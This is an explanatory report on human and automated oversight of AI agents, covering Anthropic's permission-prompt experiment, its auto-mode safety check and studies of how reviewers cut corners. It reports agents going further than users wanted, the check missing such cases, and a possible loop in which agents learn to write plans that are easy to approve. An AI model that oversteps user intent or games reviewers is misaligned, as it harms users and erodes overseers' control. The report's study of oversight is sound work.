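Anthropic also ran a controlled experiment on what people catch. A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks with an agent. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that uses a language model to block dangerous actions. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

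| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automated check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The testers' detection rate was 13.6%, and the automated check's was 89%. Using both would have raised the rate only to 89.6%, because the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the check allowed.

This experiment tests severe but rare errors more directly than most laboratory studies, since each person met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The detection rate was less than half of the 30% at which full review broke even in the hypothetical benefits agency. But the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic was also evaluating a feature that it wanted customers to adopt.

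Detection also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but unless the firm randomised when the dangerous command appeared, the later group may have included a larger share of the testers who clicked through prompts fastest.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

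### What overseers do all day

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Developers rarely watched the agent run, preferring to divide a job into small tasks and review each result. A framework that assigns "supervision" to medium risks may therefore require something that even experienced users seldom do.

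Their reviews relied on four shortcuts:

- assuming that the agent did what its plan described
- treating passed tests as proof that the code was right
- skimming the agent's output and explanations
- trusting the agent on subjects that they didn't know well

The last is the most worrying, because reviewers check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it. A caseworker dealing with an unfamiliar type of pension could do the same.

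The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while others let the agent run freely on prototypes. This informal tiering suggests that people will accept demanding review when they can see why it matters.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, as do the researchers, and all were regular users doing fairly small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues do not estimate how common each shortcut is or how many errors it lets through. Since the study, agents have started running for hours on large tasks, which makes reading everything less realistic.

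In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied oversight as a job by following eight university tutors for three months. The tutors read conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on at least five a week. The students had already received the answers, so under the definitions used here the tutors were out of the loop for each conversation, although their comments could improve later ones.

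The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive. They also felt cut off from the students and didn't know whether their comments changed anything. After two months the researchers made six changes, including filters for choosing conversations, a page for sharing cases with other tutors, messages to students, and one update of the assistant based on the tutors' comments. Tutors liked the filters and the sharing page, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery. The tutors still doubted whether their comments mattered.

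The study involved only eight people and didn't measure how many bad answers they caught, so it can't show that more satisfying work is more effective. A filter might even make oversight worse, since the most interesting conversations aren't necessarily the most harmful. But the benefits agency could easily act on the study's main finding by telling caseworkers what happened after they rejected a proposed stop, and whether anyone had fixed the cause.

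### Whether supervising wears down the supervisor

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is deeper than boredom. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, and checking only its final output misses some errors, so people have to oversee it while it works.
2. This takes sustained attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the underlying task.
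3. Long use of automation weakens all three. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over.
4. Developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, agents may become better at producing plans that are easy to approve.

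This position paper summarises the result as "oversight degrades the overseer". It presents no new data, and its evidence supports some steps of its argument better than others.

The claim about attention is well supported by decades of research on automation and by the fall in detection among Anthropic's testers. But a tired caseworker may recover after a break. The more serious claim is that people permanently lose the ability to oversee, and the paper's evidence for this comes mainly from studies of people using AI to do their work. One such study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were writing, not supervising, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches.

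If caseworkers lose skill because they no longer decide cases, they would lose it whether or not they supervised the agent. Giving them some cases to decide without the agent would help, but removing their supervisory duties would not. Showing that supervision itself does lasting damage would take a longer study, in which an agency randomly assigned caseworkers to supervise the agent or decide cases themselves, then tested both groups on unaided cases a year later.

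Two findings make it seem less inevitable that human supervisors will grow steadily more passive, though neither shows that oversight improved. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted it more often, and Kentucky's judges followed their risk tool less over time. The feedback loop in the fourth step is plausible, and the paper presents it only as a potential one.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to supervising agents as they did to search engines, because judging a web page is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and because agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, since explanations can be wrong, can anchor the reader's judgment, and do nothing to relieve the fatigue of hours of approvals. They also argue that better-trained agents will not make oversight unnecessary,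 partly because that training may depend on the same tired reviewers.

They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI, in addition to judging first and planting errors. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to game the measures.

### Fewer approvals and automated checks

An organisation can also design oversight to demand less of people's attention if they don't have enough. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement. They disagree with the designers of automated systems mainly about what happens to people who are seldom needed.

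Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone staying alert. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each run, a director authorises which records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. A similar limit would help the benefits agency contain errors that share a cause, though it wouldn't prevent a single wrongful stop on an ordinary day. If a faulty data feed led the agent to propose stopping 300 claimants' benefits on a day with a limit of 20, at least 280 of them would keep their money while staff found out why.

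Automated checks can cover the actions in between. Anthropic's check lets the agent read files and edit the current project freely, but examines riskier commands. When the check blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the check hands over to a person. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, 800 actions a day would produce about three false alarms, few enough for a caseworker to investigate properly.

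The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, found a much higher miss rate on tasks designed to be ambiguous. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems, and in its August announcement it still advises users to review changes to such systems themselves.

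In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic gives the check the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but withholds the contents of the files the agent reads, to stop hostile text from manipulating the check. At the benefits agency, it could therefore detect a payment stop that nobody had asked for, but not that an authorised stop was based on an old payslip, which is the error that would make an entitled claimant lose their income.

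Handing cases over to a person raises Bainbridge's problem again. A caseworker who sees three cases a day will see the most unusual ones and will have had little recent practice on ordinary files. An agency that reduces approvals should therefore use some of the time it saves to keep caseworkers in practice.

Most of this evidence comes from software development, so it needs adjusting before a public office relies on it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic's study found agent use concentrated in that field. Developers can usually restore an earlier version of their code and run tests that expose many mistakes within minutes. They also bear the consequences of the mistakes they miss. In a benefits office, no test can establish that someone is entitled to a payment, and the claimant suffers if the caseworker approves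 a decision too quickly.

The closest public-sector evidence comes from a trial by Google and the Singapore government of agents that help people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included unnecessary personal details in the application. In its logged reasoning, the agent sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed that it had to include everything it had been given. Filling in a form would look low-risk in most tiering schemes. IMDA's account of the trial describes the agent's mistakes but does not report how often a human reviewer caught them.
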